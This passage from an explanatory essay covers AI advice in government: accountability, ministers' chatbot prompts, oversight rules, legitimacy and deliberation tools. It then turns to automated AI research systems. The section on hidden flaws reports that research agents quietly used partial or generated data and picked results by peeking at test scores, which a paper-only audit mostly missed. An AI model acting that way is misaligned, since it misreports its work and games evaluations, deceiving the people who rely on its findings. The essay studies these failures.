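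Deloitte was not a crumple zone, since it chose the tools, controlled the checks and earned the fee. A junior employee who formatted the footnotes might have become one if the firm had blamed her, but no public information shows whether it did. The UK's Ministry of Defence seems more likely to create crumple zones. It does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI systems produce, according to Thomas (2026) in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. If a wrong figure gets through, the blame may fall on an official who did not choose the model or set the deadline.

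### Is it enough that the minister remains responsible?

The case against new rules starts from ministerial responsibility. Ministers have long relied on economists, consultants and spreadsheets without being able to check every line of the work, and they answer for the result whatever its source. Special rules for AI could weaken that responsibility, because a minister who had followed the required procedure could blame the machine. A minister who knows she will be blamed regardless has a good reason to run a careful department.

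The British government has taken a similar position. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports a freedom of information reply showing that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office. A spokesperson said that AI tools supported the work ministers directed, and that ministers made the final decisions.

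The argument is right about who should answer, but accountability as Bovens defines it includes a duty to explain. A minister can properly explain a decision only if she knows that AI was used, can see what it contributed and could have judged differently.

Ministers often won't know that AI was used. DEWR had a contract with Deloitte and had discussed AI use with the firm, but it only learned about the AI-generated citations around two months after the report was finished. A minister reading an options paper from her own officials may have even less information about whether they used AI, especially if her ministry keeps no central record of its use.

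It is even harder to see what the system contributed. The UK government's AI Playbook tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs". AlgorithmWatch points out that this assumes the reviewer can identify which parts came from AI. Suppose a housing ministry official asks a chatbot for five ways to help tenants, deletes two and rewrites the other three. The minister sees only the three remaining options, in the official's own style, and can't ask why the chatbot never suggested building more homes.

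A minister can always reject a recommendation, but to reject it for a good reason she needs time, some knowledge of her own and preferably a second analysis. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers suggests that people are often bad at telling right advice from wrong. Fourie and colleagues add that a ministry's own analytical skills may weaken as it comes to rely on language models. In their view, accountability is possible only where officials already control how they use a model and check its output.

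Ministers rarely know which junior official wrote a paragraph of human advice, but the ministry can find that official and ask her why she left an option out. A chatbot asked the same question a year later will generate a plausible new explanation, which is poor evidence of how it produced the original answer. Ministerial responsibility therefore works better if someone has kept a record. Thompson also warned that when leaders "take responsibility" for everything, the gesture can become a ritual that ends the inquiry before anyone finds out what happened.

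### What ministers' prompts reveal

Such records sometimes exist, but the public has had little success getting them. The best-known case concerns Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, who had spoken publicly about using ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 someone asked his department for his entire ChatGPT history. DSIT's *Response* (2025) refused because of the cost. The history mixed personal and official conversations, and only the official ones counted as information the department held. Separating them would have exceeded the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. The department suggested asking only for the official prompts in plain text.

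DSIT's *Response* (2025) to the narrower request, dated 11 March, contains seven prompts and ChatGPT's answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion meant, and requested simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". Only one prompt came close to asking for policy advice. When he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, ChatGPT listed ten reasons, including a lack of government support, and proposed grants and subsidies among other remedies. It cited no sources. The record shows what a minister responsible for AI policy read, but not whether it affected anything he did.

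Later requests were less successful. DSIT answered three of them on 10 April 2025. In one *Response* (2025), it confirmed that it held prompts that four other ministers had sent to ChatGPT and other AI systems, but refused to release them because the work involved would be "grossly oppressive". Such a request is legally vexatious even if the person making it has good motives. In another *Response* (2025), DSIT stated that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

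Both answers could be true if the four ministers had used only other AI systems, but a copying error is at least as likely. The refusal describes a search that returned material "unrelated to the issue of" Kyle's ChatGPT history and suggests narrowing the request to emails with a particular subject line. This makes little sense as a reply to a request about other ministers' prompts. The same passage appears in DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a request for staff emails about press coverage of the story, where it fits. Either way, the public can't tell from these replies whether the four ministers used AI for their work.

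In Germany, AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts of the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, the research minister, Dorothee Bär, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. The research ministry replied, much as Wildberger's had, that its minister had not used chatbots in office. The chancellery had missed its deadline by the time AlgorithmWatch published. Yet Merz had said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill his government was planning and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". He did not name the tool.

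Who is answerable depends largely on what counts as official use. Kendall has said that she uses AI "personally rather than at work", and Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information in a personal capacity. A minister who thinks through a policy with a chatbot at home could honestly regard this as personal use. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports no logged visits to ChatGPT by ministers from government-managed devices. The check could not detect use on a private phone, and the government keeps the logs for only six months.

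The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information law, explains in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that when staff of a public authority use AI for work, both the prompts and the output fall under the law if the authority holds a record of them. Authorities should move official material from the chatbot to their own records system. This is a sensible standard, but it depends on staff knowing what is official and making the transfer. The law also gives people access to existing records without obliging a minister to create any. Its exemption for information about policy being formulated, which is subject to a public interest test, could cover the most revealing prompts.

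AI is also making the freedom of information (FOI) system harder to run. According to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), authorities report receiving more requests written with AI, and more complex ones. Longer queues make it easier for authorities to refuse a request as too much work.

### Which rules reach policy advice?

Rules written specifically for AI might be expected to fill this gap. The table compares four sets of them, using two tasks the housing ministry might give an AI system: recommending whether a particular tenant qualifies for the rent subsidy, and recommending whether the country should have a rent subsidy at all.

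| Rules | What they cover | One tenant's eligibility | Whether to have a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk list | Listed uses, including eligibility for essential public benefits | Yes | No |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | Yes | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services | Usually | Possibly, but easy to avoid |
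| UK algorithmic transparency records | Tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or deal directly with the public | Yes | Sometimes, but only the tool |

The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers fields such as education, employment, policing, migration and public benefits. Suppliers and users of listed systems will have duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but these duties do not apply yet. The list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but nothing equivalent for ministers. A separate article of the Act requires public bodies and others to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry's ordinary clearance process would probably meet these conditions.

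Canada's directive is in some ways stricter. Before using a system, a department must assess its likely impact and publish the result. A person must have the final say on decisions with the greatest impact. The directive applies even if the system only supports an official's judgement. But it covers only administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as decisions on visas or benefit claims, so it does not cover a briefing to the cabinet.

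Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. They must also test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it and provide human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. A lawyer could argue that this covers advice on a national housing rule, but an agency could easily avoid these requirements because officials can nearly always say that the AI output was one consideration among many.

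The UK's records come closest to covering policy work, and both Consult and Redbox have one. Government policy requires departments to publish these records, though no statute does. Each record describes what a tool does, who is responsible for it and what its risks are. AlgorithmWatch found such registers useful, but they give only a limited picture of how tools influence decisions. The public can learn from them that officials had a chatbot for drafting briefings, but not whether it drafted a particular briefing on rents.

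The rules focus on individuals because a tenant who is refused money can appeal and needs to know the grounds, whereas parliament and voters are supposed to judge a policy as a whole. But a parliamentary committee also needs to know the grounds for a policy. One flawed assumption in the advice on a subsidy can affect every tenant in the country, and most of the rules don't require anyone to disclose that an AI system supplied that assumption.

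### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Extending the present rules to policy advice might not help, because most of them depend on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require, as the evidence suggests. He also argues that by promising oversight anyway, governments make it acceptable to use flawed systems and shift responsibility from those who chose a system to the staff who operate it, who become what Elish calls crumple zones.

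Green would place the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

One reply is that oversight fails because governments design it badly. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He distinguishes people who help make a decision from those who correct it afterwards, because the two groups need different support. He also borrows safeguards from democratic theory, such as requiring overseers to justify themselves, limiting their terms and having several people decide together. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024),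 Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A tired official with forty papers to clear by evening probably lacks the knowledge and perhaps the self-control.

Another reply is that citizens need a person they can question, so oversight has a purpose besides catching errors. Green's critique is compatible with this, but a named reviewer who can't explain the decision is of little use to them.

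Green's proposal suits a system with one fixed purpose, such as scoring benefit claims for fraud. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that officials use for many tasks, because no agency could justify and seek approval for each one. For policy advice, a ministry could approve categories of use in advance and then use records to check what happened in each case. The replies to Green are more persuasive with evidence, and he is right that governments should have to produce it. A ministry that claims its officials review AI advice could test this by planting errors in a few draft briefings and counting how many the officials find.

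### Logged prompts and written reasons

The simplest remedy is to keep the same kind of record for all policy advice as for a consultation. The ministry's own AI system could automatically save every prompt and answer to the policy file. A committee investigating the rent subsidy could see whether the official asked for the best policy or for arguments in favour of the minister's. It could also check whether the official tried several versions of a question. German federal guidelines and the University of Cambridge's Bennett School recommend doing so because small changes in wording can alter the answer. By comparing logs across a department, auditors could discover that ten teams had received the same slanted answer, which nobody could notice by reviewing a single paper.

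If chatbot use is logged, officials who expect to read their half-formed questions in a newspaper may switch to a chatbot on their own phones, and the ministry would then know less than before. It could reduce this risk by giving auditors and parliamentary committees access to the logs first and publishing them later, as governments do with other sensitive papers. It would also have to provide a tool good enough that staff don't want to use their own.

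Logs don't record why anyone followed the advice, so an official should also write down her reasons for accepting it. AlgorithmWatch is developing a similar principle that would require officials to show how they challenged or accepted the AI's choices. Institutions more often ask for reasons when someone departs from expert advice than when someone follows it, which makes agreeing easier. In the housing ministry, half a page would be enough. The official could write that the model recommended limiting the subsidy to districts with empty flats, that she checked the vacancy figures against the national statistics, and that a housing economist disputed the rent forecast. She would then explain why she accepted the recommendation anyway. Fourie and colleagues want a named person for each decision, and that person would sign the note.

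Officials could ask the chatbot to write the reasons too, so an auditor could pick a few notes at random each month and ask the officials to defend them in person. Without such checks the notes may become mere paperwork. AlgorithmWatch likewise says that documentation in general works only if people use it. The duty should also be in proportion to what the model did, in line with the CRAFT principle of transparency, so a spelling check would need no note.

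Consultants' contracts need equivalent terms. DEWR had approved AI for one task, and Deloitte used it for two others without saying so. A contract could require the firm to list each task it uses AI for, confirm that a named person has opened every cited source, and refund more than the last instalment if either statement is false.

Finally, governments should keep the prompts and reasons on file for at least as long as the rest of the policy papers. A rent subsidy may take years to raise rents, and by then the minister and the official who wrote the options paper may both have moved on. The Scottish Government keeps its access logs for six months, which is also the minimum the EU AI Act sets for users of high-risk systems.

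## Can government guided by AI advice be legitimate?

A government can take advice from AI systems and remain legitimate if elected officials can reject the advice in practice and citizens can examine the reasons for its decisions. Good records and an accountable minister help with both, but a minister may have no right to impose a decision even if it is perfectly documented.

"Legitimate" has two meanings here. Survey researchers ask whether people accept a government's decisions, while philosophers ask whether the government has the right to make and enforce them. The answers can differ, since tenants might gladly accept a rent subsidy designed by a secret algorithm, and landlords might reject one that parliament had properly debated.

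### Do citizens accept it?

People seem to like the speed of AI in government but dislike feeling less in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They analysed answers from 1,198 members of a British online panel, selected to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

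Each participant read about three government tasks: checking tax returns, approving welfare claims and assessing risk in bail decisions. For each task, they were randomly assigned one of five versions. In one, human officials did the work. In another, an AI system did it faster and more cheaply. The other three kept these benefits, but each added a different drawback: the state could no longer manage without the AI system, citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could find out how it reached them.

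Compared with the human version, the favourable AI version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations). It also increased people's sense that they were losing control over government by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (0.25 standard deviations). Both effects are moderate. Reading about a drawback had a much larger effect: trust fell below its level in the human version, and the sense of lost control was about 5.4, compared with 4.14 with human officials. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

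Wuttke and colleagues expect "failure by success", in which efficient AI wins support and spreads until people notice its drawbacks and turn against it. The experiment supports this only in part, because it did not follow anyone over time. The human version also described slow officials who made mistakes, so the rise in trust may be a response to faster service, whoever provides it. The versions with drawbacks described serious failures, such as officials approving AI decisions unread, which people would presumably dislike in a human office too. The loss of control in the favourable version is harder to explain in these ways, since that description contained only praise.

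The experiment covered decisions about individuals, but a survey experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, is closer to policy-making. They asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about organised discussions between citizens, and varied whether AI or people would moderate and support the discussions. Respondents were less willing to join the AI-run discussions and expected them to be of lower quality. People who thought AI was good for society reacted more favourably, so an AI-run citizens' assembly might attract too many AI enthusiasts and represent the public less well than an ordinary one.

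### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

Surveys can't establish whether people have good reason to object. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that they do. An "algocracy" is a system in which algorithms organise the information used to make decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do. The term can cover a cabinet with an AI adviser, because it doesn't require machines to seize power and people may still supervise them. Danaher was writing before today's language models, mainly about software that finds patterns in large datasets, for example to choose which taxpayers to audit.

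His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and understanding.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher believes that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results, so in his view the threat remains even if decisions improve. A court might reach more accurate verdicts by treating witnesses cruelly, but that would not make it legitimate. Anyone who rejects the first premise because they think only results matter has to explain what is wrong with that court, perhaps by counting the witnesses' suffering as one of the results.

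A more practical objection is that citizens take no part in most decisions of a representative democracy and understand few of them. Danaher does not demand that everyone know every detail. But if a state uses an algorithm to pick out likely tax evaders, he thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just be told what it does, because a state that coerces people without allowing this fails to treat them as moral equals.

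This standard is more plausible for a government as a whole than for each decision. Voters can tolerate one forecast they can't follow if they can find out the main reasons for a policy, object to it and remove the people responsible. If opaque advice shaped most of what the government did, they could judge little of its work. The damage to legitimacy therefore depends on how much of government relies on such advice.

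Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Machine-learning systems develop their own rules, which even the programmers often can't explain. And algorithms work in combination, so understanding one of them isn't enough to understand the result. He compares this to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software.

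A language model's advice is easier to examine than a computer-generated score because it includes arguments in ordinary language. If an AI adviser claims that landlords will respond to a rent subsidy by raising rents because few flats are empty, a tenants' group can dispute the vacancy figures without knowing how the model works. But the group can't tell why the adviser offered three options and left out a fourth. The second premise is therefore stronger for the choice of options than for the arguments about them.

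### Aren't human experts just as opaque?

Ministers already rely on economic models that few voters could follow, and on the hunches of experienced officials who may be unable to explain them. If relying on these doesn't make a government illegitimate, it is hard to see why relying on AI advice would.

Danaher accepts that human experts create the same problem. He sees our dependence on them as a compromise between good results and public participation, and thinks we should escape it if we can. He also expects data-mining to widen the gap between experts and everyone else. So the comparison with experts shows that AI advice isn't uniquely illegitimate, but governments could still lose legitimacy by adding more opaque advice.

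The two kinds of advice also differ in how far outsiders can challenge them. University economists can often build a rival to the finance ministry's model and publish a different forecast, but they can't do the same with a commercial language model whose training is secret. A government could reduce this difference by publishing its prompts and sources, comparing models from several suppliers and giving the opposition access to the same system. AI advice handled this way would be more open to challenge than a confidential report from a human consultant.

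Danaher does not want to ban algorithmic systems. He says they could help understaffed tax agencies catch evaders, and he takes seriously an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Zarsky suggests that privileged people may prefer human discretion because it tends to favour them. Danaher replies that programmers can build the same biases into software, but he agrees that careful design might reduce them. If a government rejected AI advice in order to protect participation, it might therefore make some of its procedures less fair.

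### Is it enough that elected people decide?

The other main defence is that the AI only advises, while the minister decides and voters can remove her. As with accountability, this defence works only if she has the time and knowledge to disagree with the advice.

Danaher doubts that human review can solve the problem in general. If nobody can interpret the system, reviewers have nothing to examine. If only a few specialists can, everyone else has to trust them, and control passes from the algorithm to the specialists. In a housing ministry, those specialists might be the officials who configure the AI adviser or the supplier's engineers, none of whom were chosen by voters.

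Better advice can make this worse. Danaher cites evidence from chess teams that pair a person with a computer, where being a top player could be a disadvantage because such players overruled the computer too often. Ministers could likewise make worse decisions by overruling an AI adviser too often. The more accurate the adviser becomes, the more reason a minister has to defer to it, and if every minister always deferred, an election would change who signs decisions but have little effect on what is decided.

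A ministry can limit this by asking the AI adviser for forecasts and setting priorities itself. For example, it could ask what each version of the rent subsidy would cost and how much rents would rise, but not which version to choose. The minister could then accept all the forecasts and still decide whether tenants should get the money ahead of hospitals. The United Arab Emirates' Cabinet AI Advisor, by contrast, presents recommendations as well as assessments.

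### Would a better adviser have any authority?

If an AI adviser had predicted rents more accurately than the ministry's economists for ten years, it might seem to have earned some power. The political philosopher David Estlund has examined this idea as "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. As Danaher summarises it, the argument for epistocracy has three premises: some political outcomes are better than others, however people decide; some people know more about how to reach the better outcomes; and decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. The conclusion is that those people should have the authority.

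Replacing "people" with "AI systems" gives an argument for letting the adviser rule. Estlund objects that superior knowledge does not by itself create a right to rule. A surgeon may know better than her patient which operation he needs, but she still needs his consent. In Danaher's account, Estlund requires that a procedure be justifiable to the people under it, for reasons they can understand and could not reasonably reject. Citizens might reasonably reject rule by experts because they suspect the experts' motives, even if the experts know more.

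Ten years of accurate forecasts is a reason anyone can understand for believing the next one, so the minister should take it seriously, and parliament should ask her why if she doesn't. But the record covers only rents. It does not show that the system weighs the interests of tenants, landlords and taxpayers correctly, and people who disagree about those interests may not accept that a correct weighting exists. The record might not even apply to next year's forecasts if the supplier has replaced the model.

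An adviser shown to be better would therefore gain credibility, and perhaps a right to have its advice considered. A law could require the minister to publish the AI system's forecast and explain any decision that departs from it. Parliament could also delegate a narrow decision to the system, much as many countries let a central bank set interest rates. The system's authority would then come from a vote that parliament could reverse, and its accuracy would only be a reason to hold that vote.

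### The Habermas Machine

AI could also increase participation, contrary to Danaher's second premise, by helping citizens work out a common position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, report the best-known test in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

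The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each member of a group privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. Another model predicted how each member would rank them, and the software used these predictions to hold a simulated election. The members, who never spoke to one another, ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to draft new versions.

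In 75 groups, the researchers compared the AI system's first statements with ones by a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI system's statement over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. But the mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after hearing criticism.

Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. After using the system, groups scored about 8 points higher on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. In an exploratory analysis, however, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement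 won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after criticism. But members' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Afterwards, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

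The study shows that people will knowingly endorse AI-written political text. But nobody lost a benefit or paid a tax because of what a group agreed, so people might still reject a decision based on such text. The assembly also heard no experts and the system did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. Agreement among 200 people does not by itself give anyone the right to bind the millions who did not take part.

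Researchers also disagree about whether these systems should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. But they trained the system to win approval, which could encourage vague, inoffensive statements. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such systems but recommends judging them by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction.

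### What later studies found

Ordinary language models may represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had several models summarise them. The models tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected their summaries. A ministry that pastes consultation replies into a chatbot leaves out the Habermas Machine's steps of predicting every member's ranking and letting people criticise the draft.

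The most direct evidence on legitimacy comes from an experiment with 181 people by Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*. An AI interviewer asked people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display showed these experiences alongside the predicted support for each policy. All participants then encountered decisions that went against their preferences. Using the display increased their trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate. Democracies depend on losers accepting results, but the experiment measured only how legitimate the decisions felt, and a government could use the same display to make people accept an unfair decision.

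A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals for people to amend or reject, not as binding policy. It also cites a study of online discussions at Stanford in which participants rated AI moderation about as highly as human moderation on several measures. The reluctance in the German survey might therefore fade with experience, although the Stanford participants had agreed to take part and may have been more open to AI from the start.

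The follow-up paper leaves open whether people would still take part honestly if the outcome affected them. A landlord who expected the system to look for a compromise might pretend to oppose any help for tenants, to pull the statement towards his real position. It is also unclear whether the method works for large groups. The paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results over two more rounds. Residents could compare the statements from each round to see where their view had disappeared, but the method still needs testing in practice.

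Other designs differ in how much of the discussion they leave to people. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take more time than most citizens have. This could include far more opinions, but a tenant whose AI representative debated a landlord's representative would not hear the landlord's reasons or have to answer them. The system in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) works with each person only before the discussion. It helps participants think through their views and tells those who want facts to look them up themselves. Participants then discuss the policy in groups of three.

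## What can AI systems do in scientific research?

AI systems can now take a computer-based study from an idea to a finished manuscript, but few of these manuscripts meet ordinary standards, and some contain serious errors that are hard to spot. People still choose the problems, do most of the laboratory work and judge what a result means. The systems do better when experts step in at a few important points than when left to run alone.

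The term "AI scientist" covers systems with different abilities. Ross King, who helped build the robot scientist Adam, distinguishes four types in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). An assistant helps with single tasks, such as searching the literature. An agentic system plans and carries out a whole study on a computer. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set area. A full AI scientist also forms hypotheses and revises them when results come in. King doesn't count a language model as an AI scientist merely because it can write a research paper.

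Three recent systems show roughly how far automation has come. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which does machine-learning research. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for people to test. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (2026) describes a team of agents that produced three cognitive science studies with human participants. The table shows what such systems do at each stage of research and what they usually leave to people.

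| Stage | What systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggest topics within a field | Choose the field and decide which problems matter |
| Literature | Search databases, summarise papers and look for earlier versions of an idea | Supply paywalled papers and knowledge of unpublished failures |
| Hypothesis | Generate, criticise and rank many candidates | Pick the ones worth testing |
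| Design | Write a plan or laboratory protocol | Check that the plan is feasible and can answer the question |
| Experiment | Write and run code | Do most laboratory work, and launch and monitor studies with participants |
| Analysis | Process data and draw charts | Notice when the numbers are meaningless |
| Write-up | Draft the whole manuscript with citations | Remove invented references and excessive claims |
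| Review | Score and criticise manuscripts | Decide what to publish |

In the cognitive-science studies, people did little more than launch and monitor the experiments and choose between versions of the final figures. Other systems cover a single stage of research. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for writing the code used in an analysis.

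### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

A user gives the AI Scientist a research area. A language model proposes ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble published work.

Next it runs the experiments. One version starts from code that people supply, while the more flexible version writes its own in four stages. It gets a basic program working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to find out which matter.

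Within each stage, the system explores a tree of attempts. A model writes a plan and the code, and ordinary software runs it. If the code crashes, or a second model that can read images flags the charts as unclear or misleading, the system marks the attempt as buggy. It then builds on several attempts at once, sometimes repairing a buggy one and otherwise improving a promising one. The best attempt from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. The system can also repeat an experiment with different random numbers to see how much the result varies.

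A model drafts a conference paper from the results and charts, searches for literature to cite and checks that the figures match their captions. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. An automated reviewer then writes five separate reviews of the paper, and a model acting as a senior editor combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

### Did its papers pass peer review?

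Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One AI paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team withdrew it, as planned, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

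The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If each of the three AI papers had a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, we would expect about two to pass, and the chance of at least one passing would be 97 per cent. The test therefore shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it does so as reliably as people. The team's own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

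People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not alter the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. However, someone would still have had to pick out the good papers from the rest.

The automated reviewer could in principle do that, and its reported accuracy seems to match that of human reviewers. The measure is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to two kinds of error:

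balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − false acceptances) + (1 − false rejections)].

On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have learned the decisions on them in training, the automated reviewer accepted 52 per cent of those that a conference had rejected and turned down 17 per cent of those it had accepted. Human reviewers had the reverse error rates, with 17 per cent false acceptances and 52 per cent false rejections. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 66 per cent, but the automated reviewer would let through about three times as many of the papers that a conference rejected.

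The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different conference, which sent some submissions to two committees to see how often the committees agreed. Still, such a lenient reviewer is a poor filter for a system that can produce unlimited papers. Lu and colleagues also used the reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer language models. Leniency alone wouldn't create that trend, but it makes the absolute scores less impressive.

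### Flaws that the paper doesn't reveal

A reviewer who reads only the paper can miss how a system got its result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 (the version behind the workshop paper). They invented a new research task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could rely on remembered answers.

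Both systems often used only part of the data they were given, or generated new data, without saying so in the paper. Both also misused the test data, which researchers set aside for a final check, by looking at test results when choosing which experiments to report. If a researcher tries five methods and reports whichever does best on the test, some of that method's success will be luck. There was no clear evidence that either system had trained on the test data.

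Luo and colleagues measured this by giving each system five candidate results and then reversing the candidates' test scores, but not their training or validation scores. A sound selection would have stayed the same. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the best candidate in 43.5 per cent of cases, down from 78.5 per cent, and the AI Scientist v2 picked the worst nearly half the time. This happened because the component that scored the candidates received their test results. Developers could presumably correct that, but someone has to look inside the system to discover it.

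An AI auditor that read only the papers identified such flaws with 53.7 per cent accuracy, little better than chance. With the full logs and code, its accuracy was 81.5 per cent. The auditor had rules written for these particular flaws, some of which the researchers had planted, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Co-Scientist does not write finished papers. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and adds any constraints, such as which laboratory methods are available. A supervisor program then divides the work among six agents, which in the published tests all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 with different instructions:

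1. The generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by writing out debates between imaginary experts.
2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and novelty. It can break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one by one.
3. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and decides which is better.
4. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and helps to remove duplicates.
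5. The evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the best ones.
6. The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

The cycle then repeats, and the scientist can add ideas or objections at any point. Because the feedback goes into the instructions, the system can improve its output without anyone retraining the model.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, a method best known from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. In the standard Elo formula, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

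*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)),

where *R*A and *R*B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points gives A a 76 per cent chance. In chess, the result of a game is a fact, but here it is a language model's opinion. On 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. This shows that Co-Scientist got better at satisfying its own judge, which is useful only if that judge can recognise a good hypothesis.

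Human experts were less enthusiastic. On 11 research goals, they ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than 2.5, the average across all four systems. The experts gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was too small for reliable conclusions.

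### What happened in the laboratory

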